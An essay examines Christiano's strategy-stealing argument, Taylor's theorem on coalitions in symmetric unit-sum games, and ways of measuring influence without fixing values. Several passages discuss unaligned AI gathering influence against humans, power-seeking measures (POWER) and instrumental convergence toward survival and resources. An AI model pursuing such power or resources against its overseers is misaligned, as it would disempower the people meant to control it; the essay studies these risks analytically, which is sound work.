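# Gathering resources now and deciding values later: the strategy-stealing argument and its limits

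## The plan: gather now, decide later

According to the strategy-stealing argument, a group that has not settled its values can avoid losing influence over the future to groups that have. It copies whatever its rivals do to gain power, keeps its gains in a form that suits many purposes, and picks the purpose later. The best-known version of the argument is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about artificial intelligence, but a charity, a state or a political movement could follow the same plan.

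Most people who care about the very long run can't say what it should contain, how to weigh happiness against freedom, or whether animals count as much as people do. *Moral reflection* is the work of answering such questions by learning facts, testing arguments and talking with people who disagree, and it may take a very long time. Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, and people today may do no better.

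The philosopher Toby Ord built a plan for humanity around this thought in his book *The Precipice*. As *What is existential security?* quotes him, humanity should first reach a point where the risk of destroying its prospects is low and stays low. It should then undertake what he calls the Long Reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential.

Ord's sequence works if everyone waits, but someone who already knows what they want has no reason to. While a *deferring coalition* (a group that postpones deciding its final values) is thinking, a *committed rival* (a competitor that has already decided) can buy land, win elections and build machines. The coalition could ask for a truce, but a real truce would have to stop economic growth as well as war, since growth can also put one side ahead. Without such a truce, the coalition needs a way to compete before it has decided on its values.

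### Christiano's claim

Christiano starts with a case in which unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its human operators don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then eventually be used for things humans like.

This hope rests on a symmetry argument that Christiano took from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Humans are treated as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI, each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and humans together hold 99% of the total.

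The plan depends on that "if", which Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. He proposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying: if the AI gets rich by running companies, the humans have their own AI run companies in the same way, and the humans get the profits.

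Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, illustrated the idea with a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, competing against a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the maximizer does until the end, when each uses the resources it has gathered for what it cares about.

*Flexible influence* is power or resources whose holder can decide later what to use them for. Christiano specified "flexible" because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. Suppose a coalition matched its rival's influence by writing some doctrine into a permanent constitution, then rejected the doctrine after a century of reflection. None of that influence would serve what the coalition now wanted.

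The need for flexibility also makes the claim harder to satisfy. A paperclip maximizer loses nothing by building factories that can only make paperclips, but the coalition has to match those factories with assets it could use for almost any purpose. Much real power, unlike money, can't be redirected that freely.

Whether a group can copy a strategy also depends on its size. One way to gain influence is to work mainly with people who share your values, and a rival can copy this only if its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority, Christiano noted, but not the other way round. He was also unsure whether a rival could copy influence gained by manoeuvring inside an institution, such as a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. That may be possible only for a group large enough to set up a different parliament.

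Christiano gave a reason to count shares of influence rather than how soon good things happen. He thought that the range of possible long-run outcomes depends mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet change. Acting faster would bring the settlement of space forward by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Leaving extinction aside, what people do now mainly changes how much weight each set of preferences will carry. If he is right, delay itself does almost no harm, and reflecting harms the coalition mainly through the share of influence it loses in the meantime.

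### What "aligned" means

The coalition in Christiano's story gathers many of its resources through AI systems, so it matters what those systems are trying to do. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) had already given a deliberately narrow definition, in which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

He compared such a system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. If the assistant buys apples because they believe the boss likes them, and the boss actually prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned, because the word describes their motive. Better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

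Christiano also separated alignment from the question of which things are right, so a group that hasn't decided on its values can still have an aligned AI. The members can't tell the AI what the universe should ultimately be used for, but they can want it to gather resources, leave them in control and ask before doing anything irreversible. An AI that tries to do those things is aligned with them.

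By 2019 Christiano was describing this as an easier goal for alignment research. It is enough for people to be able to use AI to compete as effectively as an unaligned system while leaving the choice of values open, so nobody has to write the correct human values into a machine.

### The 2013 essay and a reply to it

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, described part of this idea six years before it was called strategy-stealing. He was responding to the common fear that evolution and competition must end in a world of ruthless self-interest. He thought this was mistaken, because anyone who cares about the future, whatever their values, has reason to survive, acquire resources and fend off attackers. If he wanted a universe full of happy people and you wanted one full of copies of yourself, he wouldn't spend his time making people happy while your copies spread. He would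 gather resources much as you did, or join with others to stop you, and so keep a reasonable share to spend later.

On this account, selection does favour patience, so given enough time, the people who care about the distant future will shape it. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth. People who care about the next century may also have more children, or may use their political influence to shape institutions while others use it to win this year's fight.

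Christiano gave two reasons why history doesn't look like this. First, animals and organizations rarely expand as a deliberate step toward a distant goal, so those that like expansion for its own sake have had the advantage. Second, humans can't pass their values on intact. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation's new staff gradually move it back toward the views of the pool it hires from. He expected machines that can plan ahead and keep their goals stable to remove both obstacles. When a commenter asked why we should expect such machines to arrive in time, carry our values and survive the competition, he conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this.

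Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divided the essay's argument into three premises and argued against each: that people who care about the long run will have outsized influence, that their values are decent, and that decent people with influence will make the future go well.

Crawford challenged the second premise with a standard model from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. If well-meaning, future-minded people start at 1% of the population and spread one and a half times as fast as everyone else, they reach 60% in ten steps. But if there are also fanatics who care intensely about the future, and they start at 0.2% and spread 20% faster than the well-meaning group, the well-meaning group climbs to just over 20% and then shrinks for good. Crawford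 admitted that no fanatical movement is likely to keep up such a lead forever. He thought it just as unlikely, though, that decent people would always outpace every fanatical movement, and the essay's argument requires something close to that.

His objection to the first premise bears more directly on a deferring coalition. Careful people hesitate to do anything drastic, partly because they know they might later reject their current values, while less careful people go ahead and make some short-sighted decisions with very long effects. This is a real difficulty, but perhaps a smaller one than it looks, because Crawford's own example of drastic action is locking in one's values, which the coalition plans to put off anyway. Its scruples reduce its share of influence only where gaining influence itself takes drastic or ruthless steps.

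Crawford challenged the third premise by pointing out that even people with sole control over advanced AI could fail to align it, or could align it with values they would reject on reflection. Waiting is supposed to prevent the second failure.

### When waiting pays

Part of what the coalition gains by not committing yet is what economists call *quasi-option value*, which the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 while studying choices such as whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could afterwards restore. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn in the meantime, so the coalition gains none of this value if reflection never improves its judgement.

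This quantity is the value of learning, given that one has kept the option open. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes it from the net value of postponing, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for investment decisions. A coalition that loses ground while it thinks needs the net value.

A crude one takes three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the coalition would choose the right values if it chose today, and *q* the chance that it would choose them after reflection. Call the fraction of all influence over the long-run future that a group holds its *share*. The third number, *f*, is the *retained share*: the fraction of its starting share that the coalition still has when it finishes reflecting. Assume that resources spent on the wrong values are worth nothing. Then choosing today is worth *p*, waiting is worth *f* × *q*, and

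waiting pays when *f* × *q* > *p*, or in other words when *f* > *p* / *q*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, *f* must exceed about 0.56, so the coalition can lose up to 44% of what it started with and still benefit from waiting. In Christiano's opening case the humans begin with 99% of the influence, so they need to finish with a little over 55%. The AI's share could grow from 1% to almost 45%, and the humans would still have done better than by committing everything at the start on a 50% chance.

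That leaves a lot of room for losses, but the room shrinks quickly when the inputs change. A coalition that is already 80% likely to be right must keep about 89% of its share. One whose reflection only raises its chances from 0.5 to 0.6 must keep about 83%. Nobody can measure *p* or *q*, and a group is a poor judge of its own *p*, but the formula still shows how large a loss would make the plan fail.

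Its simplifications don't all push the same way:

- If the wrong values would still produce half as much good as the right ones, the threshold in the main example rises from 0.56 to 0.79, because choosing badly is less of a disaster. If the wrong values would do active harm, it falls.
- The formula lets a group that commits today keep its whole starting share. Committed groups have rivals too. If committing would leave the group with only 80% of its share, the threshold drops to about 0.44. Only the extra loss that comes from being undecided counts against waiting.
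- It treats twice the resources as twice as good. Someone who would be nearly as happy with a tenth of the universe as with all of it should put up with much larger losses.

### How far Christiano trusted the assumption

He said there was no clean argument for strategy-stealing and proposed it as a plausible default, to be tested by looking for ways it could fail. He concluded that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, with its failures studied as separate risks. He added that a large majority can also stop a minority from doing something bad instead of copying its strategy.

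He listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

| | Christiano's heading | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alignment | People can build powerful AI but can't get it to try to do what they want |
| 2 | Value drift over generations | Descendants don't share their ancestors' values |
| 3 | Other alignment problems | Institutions further agendas of their own |
| 4 | Human fragility | Rivals can threaten the living people whose wishes count |
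| 5 | Persuasion as fragility | Rivals can manipulate what those people want |
| 6 | Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to talk people into |
| 7 | Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy |
| 8 | Recklessness | Some actors don't mind risking destruction |
| 9 | Short-term unity and coordination | Actors with explicit goals find it easier to join forces |
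| 10 | Weird stuff with simulations | Some of our influence may run through simulated civilizations |
| 11 | Other preferences | People also care about things other than long-run influence |

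## Checking whether a proportional share is guaranteed

Christiano named his assumption after a short proof about board games and took his 99% figure from a theorem by Jessica Taylor. Both results hold under conditions that a planner can check individually.

### The argument from Hex

Hex is a two-player game on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player has two opposite sides of the board. The players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, stones never move, and the first player to connect their two sides with a chain of their own stones wins. The game can't end in a draw. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the second player can't have a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the opponent does.

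1. Suppose the second player does have a winning strategy, S.
2. The first player puts a stone on any cell and then pretends it isn't there. To her the board looks empty, with her opponent about to open the game.
3. She answers each of the opponent's moves with S, as if she were the second player.
4. If S ever tells her to play where the ignored stone sits, she already has the stone she needs. She places another one anywhere and ignores that instead.
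5. S wins for her, since an extra stone never hurts. But S also wins for her opponent, by assumption. Both players can't win, so S doesn't exist.

In a finite two-player game without draws or chance, one player must be able to force a win. In Hex, that is the first player.

The proof requires the game to be symmetric, meaning that each player has the same moves available with the same results. It also requires that an extra move is never a disadvantage. Chess fails the second condition because in some positions the player to move would rather pass. Go allows passing, but the second player normally receives compensation points, which break the symmetry.

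As Christiano pointed out in the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the first player in this proof uses a strategy that the second player could have used. This is different from copying the other player's moves, which is a much worse idea. In Go, a player who answers every move with its mirror image can lose to an opponent who fights for the centre of the board.

The proof also gives no hint of what the winning strategy is. A computer can search for it on small boards, but mathematicians have proved that for two families of games these arguments cover, finding it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Similarly, a coalition could have an equally good strategy available and never find it.

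### Taylor's theorem

In competition for influence, many players act at the same time and usually nobody wins outright, so Taylor used a different model. Each of *n* players picks an action from the same list. The result may also depend on X, a fact about the world that the players don't know. Each player receives a share of the total. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes this a *unit-sum game*, where one player's gain is the others' combined loss.

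The game is *symmetric* if a player's share depends on what everyone plays and not on who plays it. If two players swap actions, they swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

Taylor wrote this condition as a formula that the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin had published in 1986, but the formula isn't quite right. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) traces the error to how the formula relabels players, since the player who takes over someone's role doesn't get that person's action. According to *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013), the formula is stricter than symmetry when there are three or more players. In such a game with unit-sum payoffs, it would require every player to get the same share whatever anyone did. Taylor's proofs use the condition as stated in words, so the error doesn't affect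 them.

A *coalition* is a set of players who choose together. Its *policy* is a probability distribution over their joint choices, such as "toss a coin, then all play red on heads and blue on tails". Taylor asked what share a coalition can expect whatever X turns out to be.

Her Theorem 1 shows that there are symmetric unit-sum games in which any majority can take as close to everything as you like. In her example, each player names a number from 1 to *k*, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority agrees on a random number, which each outsider has only a 1 in *k* chance of matching. So no general guarantee can give a minority more than a negligible share.

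Theorem 2 concerns larger groups. Suppose a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* greater than 1. Then, given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that earns it at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total in expectation, whatever X is.

To prove this, we treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival group of *m* players. The rivals make up at most 1/*k* of all players, so the coalition has enough members to form *k* − 1 teams of *m* players. Any players left over can do whatever they like. Each team follows the rivals' policy but makes its random choices independently. For example, if the rivals toss a coin to choose between red and blue, each team tosses its own coin.

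There are now *k* groups of equal size, counting the rivals, and all of them follow the same policy independently. Swapping a team with the rivals changes nothing, so every group expects the same share. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so the rivals expect at most 1/*k*. The total is fixed, so the coalition expects the rest, which is at least (*k* − 1)/*k*.

The coalition never needs to know X. If the rivals have learned something about the world and act on it, a coalition that copies their policy benefits from their knowledge.

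The coalition also doesn't need to be better organized than its rivals, because each team only has to coordinate as well as the rivals do among themselves. This responds to Taylor's worry that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and that a large coalition may be unable to keep a shared secret.

In Christiano's opening case, humans are 99 of the 100 players. They form 99 teams of one, so *k* is 100 and they can expect at least 99%. A coalition of 66 players faces 34 rivals, so it can form only one team of 34, with 32 players left over. It is guaranteed only 50%, because the next higher guarantee requires two thirds of the players.

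| Coalition's starting share | Share that Theorem 2 guarantees | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | none | none |
| 51% | 50% | 98% |
| 66% | 50% | 76% |
| 67% | 66.7% | over 99% |
| 74% | 66.7% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% |

A majority's guarantee is weakest when it starts with just under two thirds of the resources. It is then guaranteed about 75% of its starting share. That is well above the 56% needed to make waiting worthwhile in the previous section's main example, but below the 89% needed by a coalition that is already 80% likely to have the right values.

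### How a majority can lose

Subtracting an equal share, 1/*n*, from what each player receives turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum one, in which gains and losses cancel. A reader of Taylor's post concluded that Theorem 2 just meant a majority can always at least break even in a symmetric zero-sum game. He soon withdrew the claim and linked to a counterexample.

In a simplified version, five people each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two of the five are allies and pick different colours. The other three are also allies and may even see the pair's choice before picking.

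If all three pick blue, four blue players pay a dollar each and the one red player collects $4. The pair pays $1 and collects $4, so it gains $3. If two of the three pick blue and one picks red, three blue players pay a dollar each and two red players get $1.50 each. The pair gains 50 cents and the three together lose 50 cents. The remaining options are the same with the colours reversed, so the majority loses whatever it picks.

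Two of the three can copy the pair by picking red and blue, and earn the same 50 cents. The third player then loses a dollar to the two pairs, whichever colour she picks.

This becomes a unit-sum game again if each player starts with a dollar and we count shares of the $5. The pair ends with $2.50 in total, and so do the other three. So the three, who are 60% of the players, get exactly 50% of the total, which is what Theorem 2 guarantees a coalition of that size.

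The same construction works for other sizes. If the minority has *m* members, let the players choose among *m* colours, and have each member of the minority choose a different one. If the majority can form *q* full teams of *m*, the best it can do is *q*/(*q* + 1) of the total, which is again Taylor's figure. Her bound is therefore *sharp*, meaning that nobody can prove a better guarantee for symmetric unit-sum games in general. The 66% coalition could get more than half in many games, but it can't count on that without knowing which game it is in.

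### A checklist of premises

A coalition that wants to rely on Theorem 2 should be able to answer yes to five questions.

1. Is the total fixed? If a rival can destroy part of it, copying may still bring the coalition as much per member as the rival gets, but of a much smaller total.
2. Is the game symmetric? The same action, taken with the same resources, must work equally well for everyone. A plague that kills people and leaves machines running is a better weapon for the machines.
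3. Does the coalition hold at least half? This presupposes some way of counting influence, and that the members act together.
4. Does it know the rival's policy?
5. Could the rival's actions be carried over to the coalition's own position?

Theorem 2 gives a different reply to each rival policy, so a player must know the rival's policy to use it. This is easy to overlook because "whatever strategy they use, we can use it too" sounds like a guarantee against every rival at once. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) studies a lone player who faces several opponents in symmetric zero-sum games. In some of these games, no strategy secures an equal share against opponents who each follow a different fixed strategy. In others, no strategy does so against opponents who all play alike but adapt to hurt the player. The paper concludes that a player has to model the opponents.

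A majority coalition is better placed than a lone player. If it knows X and the list of actions is finite, the coalition and its rivals are playing a two-sided zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the coalition then has a single policy that earns it (*k* − 1)/*k* whatever the rivals do. So knowing enough about either the world or its rivals can make up for ignorance of the other. If the coalition is ignorant of both, Taylor's theorem gives it no guarantee.

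In comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that the humans' AI could neither observe nor understand. Christiano replied that the humans' AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its plan, rather than literally observing the plan. Dai answered that the unaligned AI is searching for ways to reach a particular goal, and an AI working for undecided people has no such goal. Christiano agreed that this was the point at issue, because the argument assumes that good plans for a particular long-run goal can be translated into plans for gaining flexible influence.

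That may well be true, but it goes beyond Taylor's theorem, in which the coalition needs to know what its rivals will do. Christiano's coalition needs to be as good as its rivals at finding plans, which he expects because he thinks alignment research will succeed.

Taylor herself raised the doubt about carrying actions over. In her model everyone picks from one list, so copying is trivial, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have. A coalition with no harbour can't copy a rival that gets rich by charging harbour tolls, though it could copy something more general, such as "buy the crossing that traffic near you can't avoid". Taylor proposed treating actions as general methods for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. But she added that it isn't obvious how to interpret someone else's behaviour as such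 a method, and left the question open.

Anyone applying the theorem will probably have the most trouble showing that both sides can play the same action. A method general enough to work anywhere may leave out the local advantage that made the rival rich, in which case the two sides are no longer playing the same action.

### Which failures break which premise

In a review of Christiano's post, TurnTrout complained that the eleven failures it lists felt like a "grab-bag of considerations" and asked what they had in common. Another commenter sorted most of them into three groups.

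| What goes wrong | Christiano's headings | How |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals make it easier to gather influence | 1, 3, 9; partly 4, 5 and 6 | It is easier to build AIs and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and to coordinate around simple goals; some values depend on living people, and some are easier to argue for |
| The total isn't fixed | 7, 8 | A group can threaten to destroy value, may want others to have less, or can leave larger groups to pay for everyone's safety |
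| People want more than influence | 4, 5, 6, 11 | They want to stay alive, stay in touch with others and stay sane, along with much else |

In Taylor's terms, the first group breaks symmetry and the second breaks the fixed total, but the third leaves her theorem intact. She proved that a matching policy exists, but people who care about other things may decide not to follow it. A coalition could pass all five checks and still lose ground because it won't make the sacrifices its rival makes. So the checklist needs a sixth question about whether the coalition would be willing to follow the matching policy.

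The sorting leaves out value drift over generations (2) and simulations (10). Value drift doesn't fit because Taylor's game has the same players from beginning to end. The sorting also has no category for a coalition that lacks a majority, or for one that can't find out what its rival is doing. Christiano's parliament with obscure rules belongs under symmetry or under carrying actions over.

### A theorem or a list of things to check

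Dai also objected to the word "assumption" because it kept making him think that Christiano was assuming a proposition and deriving consequences from it, when his claim seemed to be that people should work to make the proposition true. Christiano answered that he did mean something one could assume for the sake of argument, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome". He agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

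Dai then pointed out that this sentence requires more than the assumption as Christiano had defined it. A proportional share of flexible influence leads to a good outcome only if people later use it well and nothing important had to happen sooner. He thought that people, himself included, switched between the narrow claim and the wider one. The difference is important for a deferring coalition because Taylor's theorem concerns how much of its share the coalition keeps and doesn't address whether its reflection goes well.

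Some other readers thought the list of failures had shown that the assumption was mostly false, and were surprised that Christiano still wanted to act as if it were roughly true. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, valued the assumption because each of its failures points to a problem that somebody has to solve. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that if people have solved alignment, control 99% of resources and aren't fighting each other, they will probably keep at least 99%. He was less sure how they would get into that position, since in the scenarios that worried him people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI systems anyway.

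A poll attached to the post asked how likely it was that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The 23 answers range from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%, and only four are above 50%. The respondents were volunteers on a forum, so the poll can't settle the question, but few of them treated the assumption as established, even though they knew the argument well. A planner who applies Taylor's theorem to a real coalition still has to show that each premise holds for that coalition.

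## Choosing what to gather: can influence be measured without assuming values?

Suppose the world contains 100 units of land and 100 units of computing power, and a deferring coalition holds 80 units of the land and 20 of the computing power. After reflection, the coalition may conclude that wild nature matters most and value each unit of land at 3 points and each unit of computing power at 1. Or it may conclude that digital minds matter most and reverse those values. Either way, the world's resources total 400 points. The coalition holds 260 of them (65%) if it cares most about nature, and 140 (35%) if it cares most about digital minds.

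Taylor's theorem guarantees half of the total to a coalition with 65% and nothing to one with 35%, so a coalition whose share could be counted as either can't tell whether it has a guarantee. It also can't tell whether copying a rival has worked. Under Christiano's assumption, copying should capture "a similar amount" of flexible influence, but that means little until somebody says how to count influence. The plan needs a *value-neutral measure*, a way of counting resources or influence that doesn't depend on which final values the holder ends up with.

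Sometimes the two sides can't agree on what counts as a gain. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an AI's power might increase if all the humans died, but humanity's would not.

### Money

Market value is the obvious candidate for measuring influence. It is the total of each resource's quantity times its price. If a unit of land trades for a unit of computing power, the coalition holds half the world's wealth, whatever it later decides to care about.

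Money is neutral because people can trade with it. Someone with $200 can buy everything that someone with $100 can buy, and more. So we can say who is better placed without knowing what either of them wants, as long as what they want is for sale when they decide. Money can't buy a community's trust, and in most countries it can't legally buy a vote.

The value of half the world's wealth also depends on what the owners of the other half want. Suppose the coalition decides that it values nature while its rival prefers computing power. They swap 20 units of computing power for 20 units of land, which gives the coalition all the land and, by its own standard, 75% of the total. But if the rival also wants land, the price jumps as soon as the coalition starts buying.

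Market prices also give very little weight to the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a guaranteed trillion dollars payable in 1,000 years is worth about 15 cents today. Two groups with equal fortunes could have very different long-run influence if one had been buying such claims.

### Primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls needed a similar measure to compare how well different societies treat their worst-off members without ruling on whose idea of a good life was correct. He proposed counting *primary goods*, the things a rational person is presumed to want whatever else they want. His list included rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect.

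Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods serve some ideas of a good life better than others. They help people who pursue individual plans, but are much less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a particular kind of community. The same year, Adina Schwartz described a socialist who finds the good life in meaningful work and believes that more than a modest amount of wealth gets in the way of it.

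Rawls's partial answer to Schwartz was that nobody has to accept a larger share, since an ascetic can give the money away. This doesn't help someone who objects to living in a rich society at all, and a coalition might come to share that objection. If it made a fortune and then decided that the world should be less industrial, it could give up the money but couldn't easily reverse the growth it had caused while getting rich. Gathering resources on a large scale may therefore already be a moral choice.

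Amartya Sen made a different objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* He thought Rawls should have looked at what people can do with goods rather than at the goods themselves. A person who can't walk needs more money than others to get around the same city. Likewise, a warehouse of computer chips is worth less to a group without engineers than to one with them.

Rawls later gave up the broader claim. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he presented primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, who can act justly and can form, revise and pursue an idea of the good. He accepted that these goods wouldn't serve every way of life equally. In reply to Sen, he assumed that citizens have at least the minimum abilities needed to take part in society, and left illness and disability mostly to later legislation.

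This narrower measure is less neutral, but it suits a coalition that is putting off the choice of its values. The coalition needs to be able to revise its idea of the good, and free speech, education and honest information protect that ability. If it counted only money, it might give them up to get more.

### Counting options and measuring control

Perhaps a coalition could ignore what its options are and count how many it has. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that, for menus with finitely many options, three conditions leave no alternative to doing exactly that:

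- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof starts with the menus {x} and {y}, which tie. Adding z to both shows that {x, z} ties with {y, z}. Since {z} and {w} also tie, adding y to both shows that {y, z} ties with {y, w}. Any two pairs therefore tie, and repeating these steps shows that larger menus of equal length tie too. Because a pair beats a single option, a longer menu always beats a shorter one.

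Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend this rule. They doubted the third condition because it ignores how similar the options are. Someone who can travel only by blue car gains little from being offered a red car and much more from being offered a train, yet the rule counts one extra option in both cases. The rule also ignores quality, so it ranks a choice among five diseases above a choice among four cures. Using it also requires deciding whether red and blue cars are two options or one, which depends on what people care about.

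Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a more sophisticated count, *empowerment*, in 2005 for robots and simulated creatures. It measures how much information an agent's next *n* actions can carry into its sensor readings *n* steps later. Formally, it is the largest mutual information between actions and later sensor readings that the agent can achieve by varying the probabilities of its actions. In a deterministic world, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. If the agent's actions make no difference to what happens, its empowerment is zero.

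Empowerment therefore ignores options that don't change the result, but it counts all distinguishable results equally, however important they are. A television remote with 1,024 channels gives its owner 10 bits of control, while the deciding vote on whether to go to war gives 1 bit.

The choice of *n* can also matter a great deal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) shows a small world where empowerment depends on whether *n* is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as *n* grows. It also shows two worlds with equal empowerment, although in one of them the agent can control what happens along the way as well as where it ends up.

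### Averaging over possible goals

Turner and colleagues proposed a measure they called POWER, which is how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals. A goal here is a *reward function* R, which gives each state of the world a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state. For an agent in state *s*,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

The *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient agents. V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, given R. E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into something like reward per step, so that the result doesn't grow without limit as agents become more patient.

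A small example has an island with no boats and two towns, East and West, joined by a road. An agent on the island must stay there, while an agent in either town can stay or move to the other. The reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent on the island gets the island's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent in East can settle in the better of the two towns, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so East has more POWER than the island.

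The ranking can reverse when the distribution changes, even if the map stays the same. Suppose the island's number is sure to lie between 0.8 and 1, perhaps because most of the goals under consideration involve a rare mineral found there. The island's POWER then rises to 0.9, while East's remains 2/3. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this sensitivity, noting that an inescapable dead end has the most POWER if the distribution puts all the reward there.

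They got round this by considering every way of relabelling which state gets which rewards. East has more POWER than the island if the high rewards belong to East or West, and less if they belong to the island, so it has more in two cases out of three. They proved that a position with more options, in a precise sense, has more POWER at least as often as it has less. However, this count gives every relabelling equal weight, and they admitted in a footnote that some may be more likely than others.

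POWER therefore still depends on values, through the distribution of goals it averages over. A deferring coalition could base that distribution on its guesses about where reflection might lead, which is easier than choosing its values now. It would also need a common scale for the goals, since multiplying every reward in one goal by ten gives that goal ten times the weight in the average. If a rival makes different guesses, the two sides can disagree about who is ahead without either making a mistake.

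The position with more POWER isn't always the better choice for most goals. In another of the paper's examples, one position can reach three end states, while a second can reach only two of those three, but more directly. A patient agent has POWER of 3/4 in the first position and 2/3 in the second, but going to the second is optimal for two thirds of goals because the first is a detour. An undecided coalition should probably take the detour anyway. If delay matters as little as Christiano thinks, the coalition loses almost nothing when it turns out to want one of the shared end states, and gains a lot when it wants the third.

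The paper's appendix also contains something close to Sen's objection. Some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win. So the appendix redefines POWER to depend on what the agent knows how to do. In its example, an agent may know how to reach only three of five end states. With the random numbers used above, this agent's POWER is 3/4, compared with 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five and 1/2 for one that acts at random. A coalition can therefore gain influence by learning, without acquiring more resources.

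### How value grows with resources

People who agree on how to count resources can still disagree about how much better it is to have twice as many. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible may think that two galaxies are twice as good as one. For someone who wants humanity to survive and live well, the second galaxy may add very little.

Value can also grow faster than resources. Wei Dai's example is *black-hole negentropy*, the capacity of a black hole to absorb entropy, or disorder. Computers that erase information produce entropy, which they have to dump somewhere, and the most entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. Doubling a black hole's mass lets it hold four times as much entropy, which is twice as much as two separate black holes of the original mass could hold. Anyone who wants as much computation as possible in the very distant future may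 therefore value resources roughly in proportion to their square.

These differences change how much a coalition can lose before waiting stops being the better choice. The opening section's main example gave a 50% chance of choosing the right values today and a 90% chance after reflection. If value is proportional to resources raised to the power *a*, waiting is better when the retained share exceeds (0.5 / 0.9) raised to the power 1/*a*.

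| How value grows | Value of holding half, compared with holding everything | Retained share needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root of resources | 71% | 31% |
| In proportion to resources | 50% | 56% |
| As the square of resources | 25% | 75% |

Attitudes to risk also depend on values. A certain half of all resources and a coin toss for all of them are equally good if value is proportional to resources. The certain half is better under diminishing returns, and the coin toss is better if value grows as the square of resources. Taylor's theorem guarantees only an expected share, which is half in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A coalition that doesn't yet know its values should probably prefer the certain half, because it can gamble that half later if it finds someone to bet with, but it can't undo a lost gamble.

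Dai raised the example as an objection to treating the future as a unit-sum game. Two groups that both want black-hole negentropy would get twice as much in total by pooling their mass, so the total depends on whether they cooperate.

### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The argument so far assumes that some things are worth gathering for nearly any purpose. AI researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. In the standard statement of it, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

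Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into separate claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

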